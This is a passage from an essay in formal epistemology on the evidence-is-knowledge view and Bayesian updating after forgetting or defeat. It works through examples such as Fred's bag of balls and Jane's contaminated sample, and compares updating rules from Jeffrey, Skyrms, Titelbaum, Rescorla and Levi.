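E=K treats the two differently. The reader of the study may still know that coffee is healthy, in which case it has probability 1 for him. Joe never knew it, and it's hard to see how forgetting could make him know it now. But Joe's probability may still go up. Suppose it was 0.5 while he remembered that his belief came from wishful thinking, since a belief formed that way is no evidence that coffee is healthy. After he forgets, he knows only that he has a belief about health from an unknown source. If 80% of his beliefs of that kind are true, the probability might be about 0.8. This is the right probability given the evidence he has left, but it rose only because he forgot the fact that discredited his belief.

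The encyclopedia also lists the problem of forgotten defeat, where someone forgets evidence that had undermined a belief. In the example of the number drawn from 1 to 100, someone with both pieces of evidence knows that the number is 50. If they forget either piece, the probability of "odd" jumps from 0 to 25/26. Forgetting a single true fact takes them from certainty in the truth to near-certainty in a falsehood, even though they calculate correctly.

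### Whether forgetting is a fault

Few people would call Talbott irrational for forgetting a dinner. Gilbert Harman argued that people with limited memories should avoid cluttering their minds with trivia, which suggests that some forgetting is a good idea. On this view, forgetting is a limitation like poor eyesight. Someone without their glasses has less evidence than usual but may reason flawlessly from what they have. Ur-prior conditionalization fits this view well because it governs only how people use what they currently know.

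It may be too lenient, though. A man could keep dropping well-supported beliefs for no reason and recalculate his probabilities perfectly each time. His credences would always fit what he then knew, but something seems wrong with how he manages his beliefs. Jennifer Carr, in "Don't Stop Believing" (2015), argues that some requirements of rationality concern how a person's beliefs at different times fit together. Carr proposes a replacement for ordinary conditionalization that lies between conservatism, which gives weight to what a person already believes, and evidentialism, which gives weight only to evidence. The careless man would violate a requirement not to throw information away, but Talbott, who simply forgot, and the traveller, whose problem comes from the guardians, would not.

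Other philosophers deny that there are any such requirements. They think rationality concerns only how a person is at a given time, so the man who drops his beliefs is no more irrational than someone with amnesia. They therefore want to replace ordinary conditionalization with a rule about fitting credences to present evidence. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to do this fail, and sketches a new one that borrows from each.

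Ur-prior conditionalization seems to be the rule these philosophers need, but it works only if the ur-prior stays the same. Suppose it would be equally reasonable for Meera to start with 0.3 for the office, 0.5 for the café and 0.2 for the train. She could use the earlier numbers on Monday and these on Tuesday. The café's probability would then go from 0.6 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, overnight, although she learned and forgot nothing. To prevent this, we would have to require her to use the same numbers on both days, which is a requirement over time. Williamson avoids the problem because his ur-prior is supposed to measure how plausible hypotheses are in themselves, so Meera can't choose a different one.

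### Accuracy

Philosophers sometimes defend an updating rule by showing that people who follow it can expect more accurate credences. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which gives a credence of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false.

Suppose that Lena, while she still knows that the number is even, asks what credence in a six would be best for her to have next week. The expected penalty for 1/3 is

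1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² = 0.222,

while for 1/6 it is

1/3 × (5/6)² + 2/3 × (1/6)² = 0.25.

So by her present evidence she would do better to keep 1/3, even if she has forgotten why by next week. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz makes a similar point about the traveller. Suppose that at the gate she can choose how her beliefs will change as she goes in, she expects no surprising evidence, and she wants her future beliefs about her path to be as accurate as possible. Schwarz says she should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. By her present evidence, a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0, while a credence of 1/2 has an expected penalty of 0.25. This argument favours the ordinary rule.

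Before the coin toss, by contrast, she knows that she will end up with memories of mountains whatever happens. If she has to choose a single credence x in the mountain path to go with those memories, the expected penalty is 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x², which is lowest when x is 1/2. The plan "have a credence of 1 if I came by the mountains and 0 if I came by the sea" does better, with an expected penalty of 0. The obvious objection is that she couldn't follow this plan, because once inside she won't be able to tell which path she took. So the accuracy argument for 1/2 depends on allowing only plans that she could follow by checking what evidence she has.

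Nilanjan Das shows in "Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization" (2019) that this difficulty is general. Das finds that any accuracy-based argument for ur-prior conditionalization needs a strong assumption. It must be rational for a person, before they have any empirical evidence, to be certain that their evidence will always be true and that they will always be able to tell by introspection what it is. E=K guarantees that evidence is true, but not that people can tell what their evidence is. The zoo visitor who mistakes a painted mule for a zebra wrongly thinks that "I saw a zebra" is part of his evidence.

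Das concludes that accuracy arguments for ur-prior conditionalization conflict with any view on which people's evidence can include substantial facts about the outside world, as it does on E=K. He thinks these arguments are unlikely to succeed even for those who reject such views. A supporter of E=K can still accept the rule, but will have to defend it in some other way. The most natural defence is that evidential probability simply is probability given one's evidence, so when the evidence changes, the probability has to be worked out again from the evidence one then has.

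### What to write down

A record can restore much of what memory loses. Suppose Talbott kept a diary in which "spaghetti" would appear with probability 0.99 if dinner was spaghetti and 0.01 if it wasn't. If the probability of spaghetti starts at 0.1, finding the entry raises it to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92. If Talbott comes to know from the diary that dinner was spaghetti, the probability returns to 1.

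It is better to record a conclusion together with the grounds for it. If Meera writes down only "not at the office", and later hears that her colleague searched just one floor, she may not see what this has to do with her umbrella. If she also writes down who searched, she can see at once that she needs to reconsider. Joe would not have mistaken a wish for something he had read if he had noted his reasons. The record should also include the evidence against a conclusion, since someone who keeps only half of the evidence about the number from 1 to 100 will be almost sure that it is odd.

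To update a probability after forgetting the evidence behind it, you need a record of that evidence as well as the probability. Suppose Lena's notebook says only "probability of a six: 1/3", and she now learns that the die landed on a number greater than three. If the 1/3 came from knowing that the number was even, the new probability is 1/2. If it came from knowing that the number was greater than three, she has learned nothing new and the probability is still 1/3. If it came from knowing that the number was one, three or six, the new probability is 1. She can't tell which of these is right from the 1/3 alone.

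## Recomputing when counter-evidence destroys knowledge

Fred looks at a red ball and a black ball and puts both into an empty bag. He then repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After 10,000 draws he has seen only red. The black ball has been in the bag the whole time, so the draws are misleading evidence. But it is hard to believe that Fred still knows that a black ball went in.

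Williamson used this example in *Knowledge and Its Limits* to show that people can lose evidence without forgetting anything. At first Fred knows that a black ball went in, so by E=K that proposition has probability 1. On Williamson's account, the draws destroy this knowledge, so the proposition drops out of Fred's evidence. Ur-prior conditionalization then recomputes its probability from what he still knows, including the 10,000 red draws.

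Fred presumably still knows that he seemed to see a black ball go in. Suppose that, before any draws, this smaller body of evidence gives "a black ball went in" a probability of 0.999999, and leaves 0.000001 for the rival hypothesis that only red went in. The odds are then 999,999 to 1. A red draw has a probability of 1/2 if the bag holds one ball of each colour, and 1 if it holds only red, so each red draw halves the odds. Twenty of them divide the odds by 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576:

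999,999 / 1,048,576 = 0.954, and 0.954 / 1.954 = 0.49.

| Red draws in a row | Probability that a black ball went in, starting from 0.999999 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1 |

Ordinary conditionalization gives the last column, because even 10,000 reds in a row had a probability above 0 on Fred's original evidence (1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A difference of one in a million at the start therefore determines whether the draws have an overwhelming effect or none.

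On Williamson's account, Fred moves from the last column to the middle one when he loses his knowledge. The probability drops from 1 to 0.999 if that happens after ten draws, and to 0.0009 if it happens after thirty. The formula gives the values before and after the loss, but it doesn't determine when the loss occurs. Fred may not be able to tell either, since people don't always know what they know.

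### Why the proposition leaves the evidence

Let k be "a black ball went in", let e be Fred's evidence before the draws, and let d be the record of the draws. Since e includes k, e entails k. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so "e and d" also entails k, and P(k | e and d) = 1. Whatever else Fred learns, k will still have probability 1 as long as it stays in his evidence.

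The probability of k can therefore fall only after k has been lost from the evidence, so a low probability can't have caused the loss. This is a problem for E=K and for any other view on which a person's evidence entails what they know.

One might try to avoid this problem with a test: Fred sets k aside, calculates its probability given everything else he knows, and drops k if that probability is low. After thirty red draws the probability is 0.0009, so he would drop k.

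But Fred also knows that nobody has taken a ball out of the bag. If he sets that aside and keeps k, a long enough run of reds makes it nearly certain that the black ball is gone. He also knows that he is equally likely to pick either ball. If he sets that aside and keeps the rest, the same run makes it nearly certain that something is wrong with how he draws, perhaps because the black ball is caught in the lining. Each of these propositions fails the test, although giving up any one of them would be enough to make sense of the draws, so something other than the test has to determine which of them Fred stops knowing.

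### Belief, safety and fallibility

The simplest explanation is that Fred stops believing that a black ball went in. Knowledge requires belief, so he no longer knows it, and Moeller notes that strong misleading evidence often destroys knowledge in this way. But this explanation doesn't show why Fred ought to stop believing it, since k has probability 1 on his evidence until he does. It also makes his evidence depend on his temperament, because k keeps its probability of 1 if he is stubborn but drops to practically 0 if he is open-minded.

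Perhaps the draws destroy Fred's knowledge by making his belief unsafe, meaning that he could now easily have been wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio (2010) argues in *Unreasonable Knowledge* that this needn't happen. Fred formed his belief by looking at the balls in good conditions, and the draws don't change how reliable that was. If he merely keeps the belief, it is as safe as before, unless he could easily have switched to believing that there was no black ball. Someone who wavers might lose his knowledge in this way, but a sufficiently stubborn person would not.

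A defender of the safety explanation could reply that Fred has changed his method from believing what he saw to believing what he saw despite 10,000 contrary draws, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that a bad method can be safe on a particular occasion. For example, a barometer that is accurate only at low air pressure could not easily mislead someone who uses it only high in the mountains. After a detailed study of safety, Moeller also concludes that it can't explain every case in which people judge that knowledge has been lost.

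Undercutting works better for Suzy, because her friend's warning about the red lamp gives her a reason not to rely on how the object looked. In Fred's case, the draws make it likely that he misperceived the black ball if it is an open question whether one went in. But as long as k is part of his evidence, that question isn't open, and the draws give him no reason to distrust his eyes. An explanation that starts from doubts about his eyesight therefore assumes that k is no longer part of his evidence.

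Joshua DiPaolo has suggested that information about one's own fallibility can remove evidence. This fits some cases Moeller describes. A doctor makes a correct diagnosis and then realizes that she has been awake for 36 hours. A climber correctly checks that everything is ready for the descent, and then gets strong but misleading evidence that he has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair thinking without the person noticing. Neither has learned anything new about the patient or the mountain, but it seems wrong for them to keep relying on their conclusions as before.

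An advantage of DiPaolo's suggestion is that evidence can remove a conclusion without first making it improbable. The suggestion needs a limit, though, because the doctor surely still knows some things about the patient, such as the temperature on the chart. It also doesn't obviously cover Fred, who has learned about coloured balls and not about himself. Each of the four explanations fits some cases of lost knowledge, but none accounts for the bag case on its own.

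### Whether the ball is still there

Perhaps the bag example needs no such explanation, because Fred should not change his mind about k. Rescorla (2024) defends this answer in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*. If someone really is certain that a black ball went into the bag, 10,000 red draws give them no good reason to stop being certain, because unlikely events sometimes happen. They should instead come to doubt that the black ball is still in the bag, since it might have escaped through a small hole.

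The calculation works just as well for this doubt. Suppose Fred is certain that the black ball went in and, when he starts to draw, gives a probability of 0.999999 to its still being there. Twenty red draws lower that probability to 0.49, and thirty lower it to 0.0009, while "a black ball went in" stays at 1. Ordinary conditionalization gives these results without any loss of evidence. This also plausibly explains why the example is so persuasive, since people who feel sure that there is no black ball in the bag may not ask whether there ever was one.

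But this reply isn't available in Lasonen-Aarnio's version of the example, where Fred remains certain throughout that the contents of the bag haven't changed. If he is also certain that his draws are fair, Rescorla's position implies that he should attribute the 10,000 reds to chance and give black a probability of 1/2 on the next draw, which is hard to accept. Rescorla can say that Fred perhaps shouldn't have been certain to begin with, and that if he had started at 0.999999, the draws would have changed his mind.

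A supporter of E=K can't say the same about evidential probability. If Fred knew that a black ball went in, the evidential probability that it did was 1, even if his credence was only 0.999999. Rescorla is concerned with credences. He agrees that people can lose certainties, but only through evidence that had probability 0 beforehand, and the red draws had a probability above 0.

### Knowing unreasonably

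Fred may instead go on knowing that a black ball went in, provided he goes on believing it. Lasonen-Aarnio defends this view for at least some cases of apparent defeat, but adds that people like Fred are being unreasonable. Reasonable people manage their beliefs by policies that generally lead to knowledge and avoid error. Sticking to a belief whatever happens is a poor policy, but on this view someone can follow a poor policy and still know.

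The argument depends on the difference between a good rule and a rule that it is good to adopt. One example is the rule "believe what you see to be so, even if you have evidence that your eyes are deceiving you". Anyone who manages to follow it believes only truths, because nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red. But people who adopt the rule will also tend to believe what they only seem to see. When they have evidence that their eyes are deceiving them, it is often correct, so they will form many false beliefs.

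A numerical example shows how bad Fred's policy could be. Suppose a billion people each believe they have put one red and one black ball into a bag, but one in a million has put in only red. Everyone draws thirty times. All of the roughly 1,000 mistaken people see thirty reds, and so does about one of the others. If everyone who sees thirty reds keeps the original belief, roughly 1,000 people are wrong and one is right. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, the one who is right may still know that a black ball went in, even though the policy failed nearly everyone who saw thirty reds.

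Most people still think that Fred's knowledge is gone. Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation is that they judge whether a belief is knowledge by asking whether it is reasonable. This shortcut is useful because people ordinarily know things by forming their beliefs reasonably, but it goes wrong in unusual cases. We may also be reluctant to credit Fred with knowledge because this might encourage others to imitate him. Lasonen-Aarnio compares him to a mountaineer who foolishly leaves her spare gas behind and reaches the summit only because she is not carrying it.

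Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also doubt that knowledge requires the absence of defeaters, but they explain the requirement's appeal differently. They start from the norm that one ought to believe only what one knows. On a natural application to Fred, the draws give him reason to suspect that he is breaking this norm, and we easily confuse his having reason to suspect this with his actually breaking it.

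These explanations are plausible, but combining the view with E=K has the awkward result that two people can make the same observations and only the unreasonable one has evidence that favours a bet. Suppose two people have each seen thirty reds drawn from a bag that contains a black ball, and only the stubborn one still believes, and still knows, that the black ball went in. Both are offered a bet that wins £3 if the next ball is black and loses £1 if it is red. On the stubborn person's evidence, the probability of black is 1/2, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or £1. On the other person's evidence, the probability is less than 0.0005, so the bet is worth about −£1.

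### Improbable knowing

Perhaps Fred is like Jack, who may still know the football result even though it is very improbable on his evidence that he knows it. Williamson (2013) argues in *Very Improbable Knowing* that a person can know something in this situation.

His main example is an unmarked clock with a single hand. Suppose the hand can point to any whole minute on a twelve-hour dial, and someone looking from across the room can place it only to within five minutes. If it points to 4:00, they know only that it is somewhere from 3:55 to 4:05, which leaves eleven positions open. If it pointed to 4:01, they would know only that it was from 3:56 to 4:06, so they would not know that it was from 3:55 to 4:05. Each of the other nine positions would also leave open a time outside that range. They therefore know that the hand is from 3:55 to 4:05 only if it is exactly at 4:00. If the eleven positions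 are equally probable, "it is from 3:55 to 4:05" has probability 1, but "I know that it is from 3:55 to 4:05" has probability only 1/11.

A finer dial lowers the probability further. If the hand can point to any second and the viewer's eyesight is no better, the viewer cannot rule out 300 positions on either side of the true one, and the probability falls to 1/601. In general it is 1/(2h + 1), where h is the maximum number of steps by which the viewer might be off. Williamson shows that cases of improbable knowing remain even if h can vary and the hand can appear to be somewhere other than where it is.

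Suzy may be another such case. Suppose that after her friend's warning, the probability of a red lamp is 0.95 on her evidence, and that she knows the object's colour only if the lamp was normal. If she still knows that the object is red, then "it is red" has probability 1 on her evidence, while "I know that it is red" has probability at most 0.05. On this account, people who say that she no longer knows are treating an improbable claim as a false one.

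Williamson thinks this confusion has a practical source. He imagines that it is rational for Hamlet to do something if, and only if, Hamlet knows a certain fact. Hamlet knows this fact, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson says that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if he fails to, his misleading evidence is a good excuse but not a justification. Denying that Hamlet knows is tempting because it would resolve the conflict between his knowledge and his evidence.

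Williamson leaves open how far this extends to ordinary cases of defeat. It doesn't seem to extend well to the bag case. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that if k is still part of Fred's evidence, the draws give him little reason to think that he doesn't know it. He saw the ball go in, he still believes that it did, and nothing suggests that his belief is true only by luck. If k is not part of his evidence, it is improbable that he knows it, but only because k itself is improbable. So Fred doesn't seem to be in the strange position of knowing k when it is improbable on his evidence that he does.

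Lasonen-Aarnio adds a problem about people who start out knowing that they know, knowing that they know that they know, and so on. Counter-evidence might make only one of these higher levels of knowledge improbable. It is hard to see why anyone would then deny that the person knows the original fact.

### A book with a mistake in it

If counter-evidence does destroy knowledge, this poses a problem for closure, the principle that competent deduction extends what one knows. Moeller, developing a point of Hawthorne's, describes someone who has learned many facts from a trustworthy book. Suppose Nadia has learned 1,000, and she deduces and comes to know that all of them are true. A historian she trusts then tells her, wrongly, that one of the 1,000 claims is false, without saying which.

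It seems that Nadia no longer knows that all the claims are true. It would be too sceptical to say that she has stopped knowing every one of them, and arbitrary to say that she has stopped knowing particular ones, since the historian didn't indicate which was wrong. So it is natural to think that she still knows each claim. But then she can go through the book again, repeat her deduction and, by closure, know that all the claims are true, even though she remembers the historian's warning. So either closure fails or the warning doesn't prevent her from knowing that all the claims are true.

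The conflict can arise with only one premise. A mathematician might know a premise extremely well and deduce a theorem from it by a long, correct proof. If an expert then wrongly tells her that the theorem is false, she may reasonably doubt the proof rather than the premise. If she works through the proof again just as competently, closure implies that she knows the theorem again, even though she has no answer to the expert.

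We could say that deduction yields knowledge only in the absence of defeaters, but Moeller argues that it is difficult to make this principle both true and informative. If a defeater is anything that prevents someone from knowing, the principle is almost uninformative, since a correct guess would also be knowledge whenever nothing prevented it from being knowledge. If a defeater is evidence that weakens the support for the conclusion, the expert's remark isn't one, because the mathematician's evidence still includes a premise that entails the theorem. And if a defeater is a state of mind, such as her memory of the remark, she could regain her knowledge by taking a pill to forget it and then repeating the proof, which is surely wrong.

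Williamson would rather keep closure. In a case like Nadia's, he can say that she knows all the claims together but that it is very improbable on her evidence that she does. If the probability that she knows any given claim is 0.99, and the claims are independent, the probability that she knows all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, even before the historian speaks. Moeller replies that this argument for improbable knowing depends on closure. If defeat already gives us reason to doubt closure, this may be another case in which closure fails.

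Closure makes no difference to the probability that E=K assigns here. If Nadia still knows each of the 1,000 claims, they are all part of her evidence, and together they entail that all 1,000 are true. That conclusion therefore keeps its probability of 1, even if the historian's warning has destroyed her knowledge of it. But someone who accepted that exactly one claim was false, and had no idea which, would give each claim a probability of 0.999 and "all 1,000 are true" a probability of 0.

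## Updating rules that let a probability fall from 1

Once Fred has stopped knowing that a black ball went in, ur-prior conditionalization gives him new probabilities. Philosophers have proposed several other rules for giving up a certainty, or for never reaching it. A laboratory case from Rescorla shows how these rules differ.

Suppose that on Monday Jane, a scientist, gives a water sample a 0.5 probability of being contaminated. Her instrument reads "high" for 90% of contaminated samples and 10% of clean ones, and otherwise reads "low", so contamination has a probability of 0.9 given a high reading and 0.1 given a low one. On Tuesday her assistant reports a high reading. Jane becomes certain of it and raises her probability of contamination to 0.9. On Wednesday she checks the instrument's log and sees that the reading was low, so her assistant was mistaken or lying. The sensible probability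 of contamination is now 0.1, but "low" has had probability 0 since Tuesday, so the ratio formula would require dividing by 0.

Rescorla also describes a harder variant. This time the reading really was high, but on Wednesday Jane learns that her assistant is a pathological liar. If the assistant's reports have nothing to do with the readings, Jane's probability for contamination should go back to 0.5.

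These rules are about credences. By E=K, Jane doesn't lose evidence in either version, because a liar's report never gave her knowledge of the reading, even when it was true. She would lose evidence if the assistant were honest, she knew the reading, and a trusted colleague then told her, wrongly, that the assistant makes readings up. The arithmetic would be the same as in the liar case, so any rule that fails in that case would fail in this one too.

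### Never letting the report reach 1

Richard Jeffrey thought that experience rarely justifies complete certainty about the world. On his view, the report should raise Jane's credence in a high reading to something short of 1, such as 0.95, and leave 0.05 for a low one. Her new credence in contamination is then an average of her old conditional credences, weighted by her new credences in the readings:

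new P(h) = P(h | high) × new P(high) + P(h | low) × new P(low)

= 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If the log then lowers her credence in "high" to 0.02, the same formula gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.12. This updating rule, called Jeffrey conditionalization, works for any set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. It assumes that the conditional credences stay fixed, a condition called rigidity.

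Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* has an example that shows why ordinary conditionalization can't replace Jeffrey's rule. Someone starts with credences of 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is neither. They then see it in dim light, and their credences change to 1/100, 99/100 and 0. They have become certain only that the vase is blue or green, and conditionalizing on that would give "the vase is green and a fair coin landed heads" a probability of 1/4. Jeffrey's rule gives 99/200, which is clearly better for someone who is nearly sure that the vase is green.

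The rule helps only if Jane's probability for a proposition stays below 1. If she were already certain of it, it would have probability 1 given each reading, and any weighted average of 1s is 1.

Jeffrey's formula also doesn't specify the source of the 0.95. He attributed such changes to sensory stimulation that a person may be unable to put into words. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, objects with a dilemma. If Jane has no information about what changed her credence, she can't examine whether the change was justified. If she has such information, she can conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. Levi compares Jane's case with that of a witness who has only a hazy impression of a car's colour. If the witness says "red", we might reasonably set the probability that the car is red at 0.85, but we would be conditionalizing on the witness's report.

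The liar case makes this objection more pressing. Suppose one assistant in ten is a liar, and that on Monday Jane regards whether the assistant is a liar as independent of the reading. After she applies Jeffrey's rule to "high" and "low", "high and liar" has probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Dividing by 0.1, the probability of "liar", gives 0.95, so learning that the assistant is a liar doesn't change her credence in a high reading.

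Jonathan Weisberg used this kind of result to argue that Jeffrey's rule cannot accommodate undercutting defeat. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* presents the argument using the example of a tablecloth seen in tricky lighting, and objects that the argument relies on an unjustified premise. Miller argues that updating is only one part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part needn't preserve independence. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* instead proposes a new rule for evidence whose significance depends on background theories.

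Jane can avoid the problem by conditionalizing on the fact that the assistant reported "high". If honest assistants are always right and liars say "high" half the time whatever the reading, the probability of a high reading is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is again 0.95. If she learns on Wednesday that the assistant is a liar, this probability drops to 0.5. The other method gives a different result on Wednesday even though it also gave 0.95 on Tuesday, so what Jane takes herself to have learned on Tuesday affects her later probabilities. Conditionalizing on the report also gives "the assistant reported a high reading" a probability of 1, which Jeffrey hoped to avoid.

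### Keeping the earlier probabilities

If Jane does become certain, she could keep a record that lets her undo the update. Brian Skyrms (1983), in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, points out that conditionalizing destroys information. Once "low" has probability 0, Jane's credences no longer show that a low reading would have made contamination improbable, so without a record she can't "deconditionalize" if the report turns out to be wrong.

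The first of his three remedies, which he credits to Bill Tait, is to store the old assignment alongside the new one. Jane's entry for contamination becomes the pair (0.5, 0.9). When the log shows a low reading, she goes back to the most recent assignment that gave "low" a positive probability. That is Monday's, which gave 0.05 to "low and contaminated" and 0.45 to "low and clean", so the probability of contamination becomes 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The drawback is that every entry grows with each update.

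The second remedy is to leave a tiny probability on what the evidence rules out. If Jane keeps a probability of one in a million for "low" and divides it between contaminated and clean in the old ratio of 1 to 9, she can recover the 0.1 later. But she might mistake this tiny number for a genuine small probability, and after a few more updates the information is lost for practical purposes. Infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number, would solve both problems, but Skyrms admits that using them makes the idea of building a practical system a joke.

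The third remedy is a diary, which is ur-prior conditionalization with the total evidence written down. Jane keeps her original probabilities and a list of everything she has learned, and she conditionalizes the originals on the whole list whenever she needs a current probability. She corrects an error by deleting or replacing the entry. Replacing "high" with "low" gives 0.1, and deleting "high" without replacing it gives 0.5.

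A long diary takes up a lot of space, but Skyrms points out that a summary is sometimes enough. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, only the numbers of tosses and heads matter. If every bias was equally probable at first, 31 heads in 50 tosses make the probability of heads on the next toss 32/52, or about 0.62.

Summaries make errors harder to correct, though. Suppose we learn that someone invented one session of ten tosses. If the invented session had nine heads, the genuine tosses give 23/42, or about 0.55. If it had four, they give 28/42, or about 0.67. Someone who kept only the totals can't tell which figure to use.

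Skyrms explains how to delete an entry but, as Rescorla points out, doesn't model what leads a person to delete it. Jane has to decide for herself that the news about her assistant discredits "high".

### Comparing certainties at two times

Michael Titelbaum's *Quitting Certainties* (2013) has a rule that relates a person's credences at any two times. Smith (2013), in *Quitting Certainties*, a review with the same title as the book, states it roughly as follows:

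later P(h | certainties lost in between) = earlier P(h | certainties gained in between).

The rule applies only if both conditions have a positive probability at the relevant time. When a person loses no certainties, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

In the liar case, Jane loses the certainty "high" between Tuesday and Wednesday and gains "my assistant is a liar". Since the assistant's character is irrelevant to contamination, the rule sets her Wednesday credence in contamination, given a high reading, equal to her Tuesday credence of 0.9. This is correct, but it doesn't determine her unconditional Wednesday credence in contamination. To find that, she should compare Wednesday with Monday. She has lost no evidence since Monday, and the facts she has learned about her assistant, taken together, are irrelevant to contamination, so her credence should be 0.5. If the log shows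 "low" instead, comparing Tuesday with Wednesday gives no result, because "low" had probability 0 on Tuesday, but comparing Monday with Wednesday gives 0.1.

Titelbaum's rule comes from the idea that it should make no difference whether a person is certain of A and supposes B, or is certain of B and supposes A. Wilson (2014), in another review called *Quitting Certainties*, notes that the rule gives essentially the same results as ur-prior conditionalization if each body of evidence permits only one set of credences. One advantage of the rule is that Jane can use it without knowing what her credences were before she had any evidence.

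Smith objects that memories usually fade gradually. Suppose someone sees a die land on six and slowly forgets it. If they have no other relevant certainties, the rule requires their credence in a six to drop from 1 to 1/6 as soon as they stop being certain of it. Perhaps they are still certain that they seem to remember a six, which might support a credence of 0.99, but when that certainty goes, their credence has to fall to 1/6. Jeffrey's rule allows a gradual decline only if they were never certain of the six.

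Titelbaum acknowledges that defeat is also a problem. In his framework, the modeler specifies what Jane is certain of on each day. The model then gives the right credences for those certainties, but it doesn't explain how the report made her certain of the reading or why the news about her assistant ended that certainty. In a passage that Rescorla quotes, Titelbaum says of such cases that "nothing in the model is tracking e's influence on h".

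### Learning something that had probability 0

Rescorla's own proposal is to let people update on propositions with probability 0, which scientists routinely do. Suppose Jane's instrument can give any reading from 0 to 1, all equally probable. Every exact reading then has probability 0, so "the reading isn't exactly 0.3" has probability 1. If she sees 0.3, she should give up that certainty.

The ratio formula can't be used here because it would divide by 0. One could condition on a small interval around 0.3 and let it shrink, but *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that such limits don't in general give a conditional probability distribution. Rescorla uses Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory, which treats a proposition with probability 0 as one of a family, such as all the possible readings. The theory assigns conditional probabilities for the whole family at once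 and requires their weighted average to match the unconditional probabilities.

For example, suppose the probability of contamination is 1/2 given any reading up to 0.5, and 3/4 given any higher reading. The average is 5/8, so that must be the probability of contamination before Jane sees a reading. If her assistant reports 0.3, the probability falls to 1/2. If she then discovers that the reading was really 0.8, it rises to 3/4.

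With only two readings, the averaging requirement is satisfied on Monday because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On Tuesday, "low" has a weight of 0, so any probability of contamination given "low" would satisfy the requirement. Rescorla therefore adds a version of rigidity. If Jane's credences change only because she has become certain of a reading, her conditional credences should stay the same. She can then still use Monday's 0.1 on Wednesday. Unlike Skyrms's diary, this method doesn't require her to keep the rest of Monday's credences.

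Even true evidence can remove a certainty in this way. In another of Rescorla's examples, a rabid dog bites Pierre in nineteenth-century Paris on his 35th birthday. Pierre becomes certain that he will die before he is 37, because he assigns probability 0 to there being an effective vaccine. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine, and his credence that he will die before 37 falls from 1 to 1/2. It is true both that he had rabies and that he received the vaccine. He gives up a conclusion he drew from the first fact.

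The liar case is different because Jane has to give up the true report itself. Rescorla's method lets a person replace an old answer to a question with a new one that conflicts with it, or add further answers while keeping the ones they have. "My assistant is a liar" neither conflicts with "the reading was high" nor answers the question about the reading. Like Fred's red draws, the liar claim had a positive probability beforehand, so ordinary conditionalization applies and leaves "high" at 1. Rescorla acknowledges that his framework can't model this case and hopes to extend it.

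This is a serious gap for supporters of E=K. They need a rule for cases where misleading testimony defeats someone's knowledge of a truth, but Rescorla's method works most neatly for false readings, which on their view were never evidence.

### Contracting what one accepts

Isaac Levi separated what a person accepts from how they assign probabilities. While Jane fully believes that the reading was high, she gives it probability 1, and a low reading isn't a serious possibility for her. She can still have good reason to change her mind later. Hansson reports in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility* (2010) that Levi distinguished infallibility from incorrigibility and remarked that many authors, including Charles Peirce, seemed unaware of the difference. In Levi's terms, Jane treats her present beliefs as infallible (free from error) but not as incorrigible (permanent).

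Levi's studies in the 1970s set much of the agenda for research on belief change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the AGM model. In this tradition, expansion adds a proposition to what someone accepts, and contraction removes one. To accept that the reading was low, Jane first removes "high" and then adds "low".

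Contraction can require a choice. Suppose Jane accepts that the assistant reported "high" and that whatever the assistant reports is true. Together these entail "high", so to give up "high" she must also give up at least one of them, and the logic doesn't determine which.

Levi gets the new probabilities from what he calls a confirmational commitment, which specifies the probabilities that go with each set of beliefs a person might come to hold. Jane's commitment gives contamination 0.5 on her background beliefs, 0.9 if she adds "high" and 0.1 if she adds "low". Contracting to remove "high" therefore takes her from 0.9 back to 0.5, and expanding to add "low" then takes her to 0.1. This resembles ur-prior conditionalization, except that Levi allows people to change the commitment when they have good reason.

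In the liar case, contraction alone gives the right answer of 0.5, but it is hard to explain why Jane should contract. The news about her assistant is consistent with a high reading, and in the AGM model, revising by something consistent with what one accepts adds it without removing anything (a form of the Preservation principle). From Jane's point of view on Tuesday, giving up "high" would mean giving up a truth. Levi requires a good reason for contracting, and it isn't obvious how discrediting a belief's source can be one for someone who doesn't see it as a serious possibility that the belief is false.

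Gärdenfors also proposed axioms for contracting probabilities directly. Olsson, in *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (1995), explains that if a person gives up a proposition and then adds it back, the axioms require the old probabilities to return. But they leave open how far the proposition's probability should fall and how to divide the probability that this frees up. Suppose a detective gives two suspects 1/2 each and a third 0. If she then stops being certain that it was one of the first two, the axioms allow her to give them 1/16 each and the third 14/16. Olsson thinks this is wrong, because withdrawing a belief shouldn't make her less uncertain overall, and he proposes an extra axiom to prevent it.

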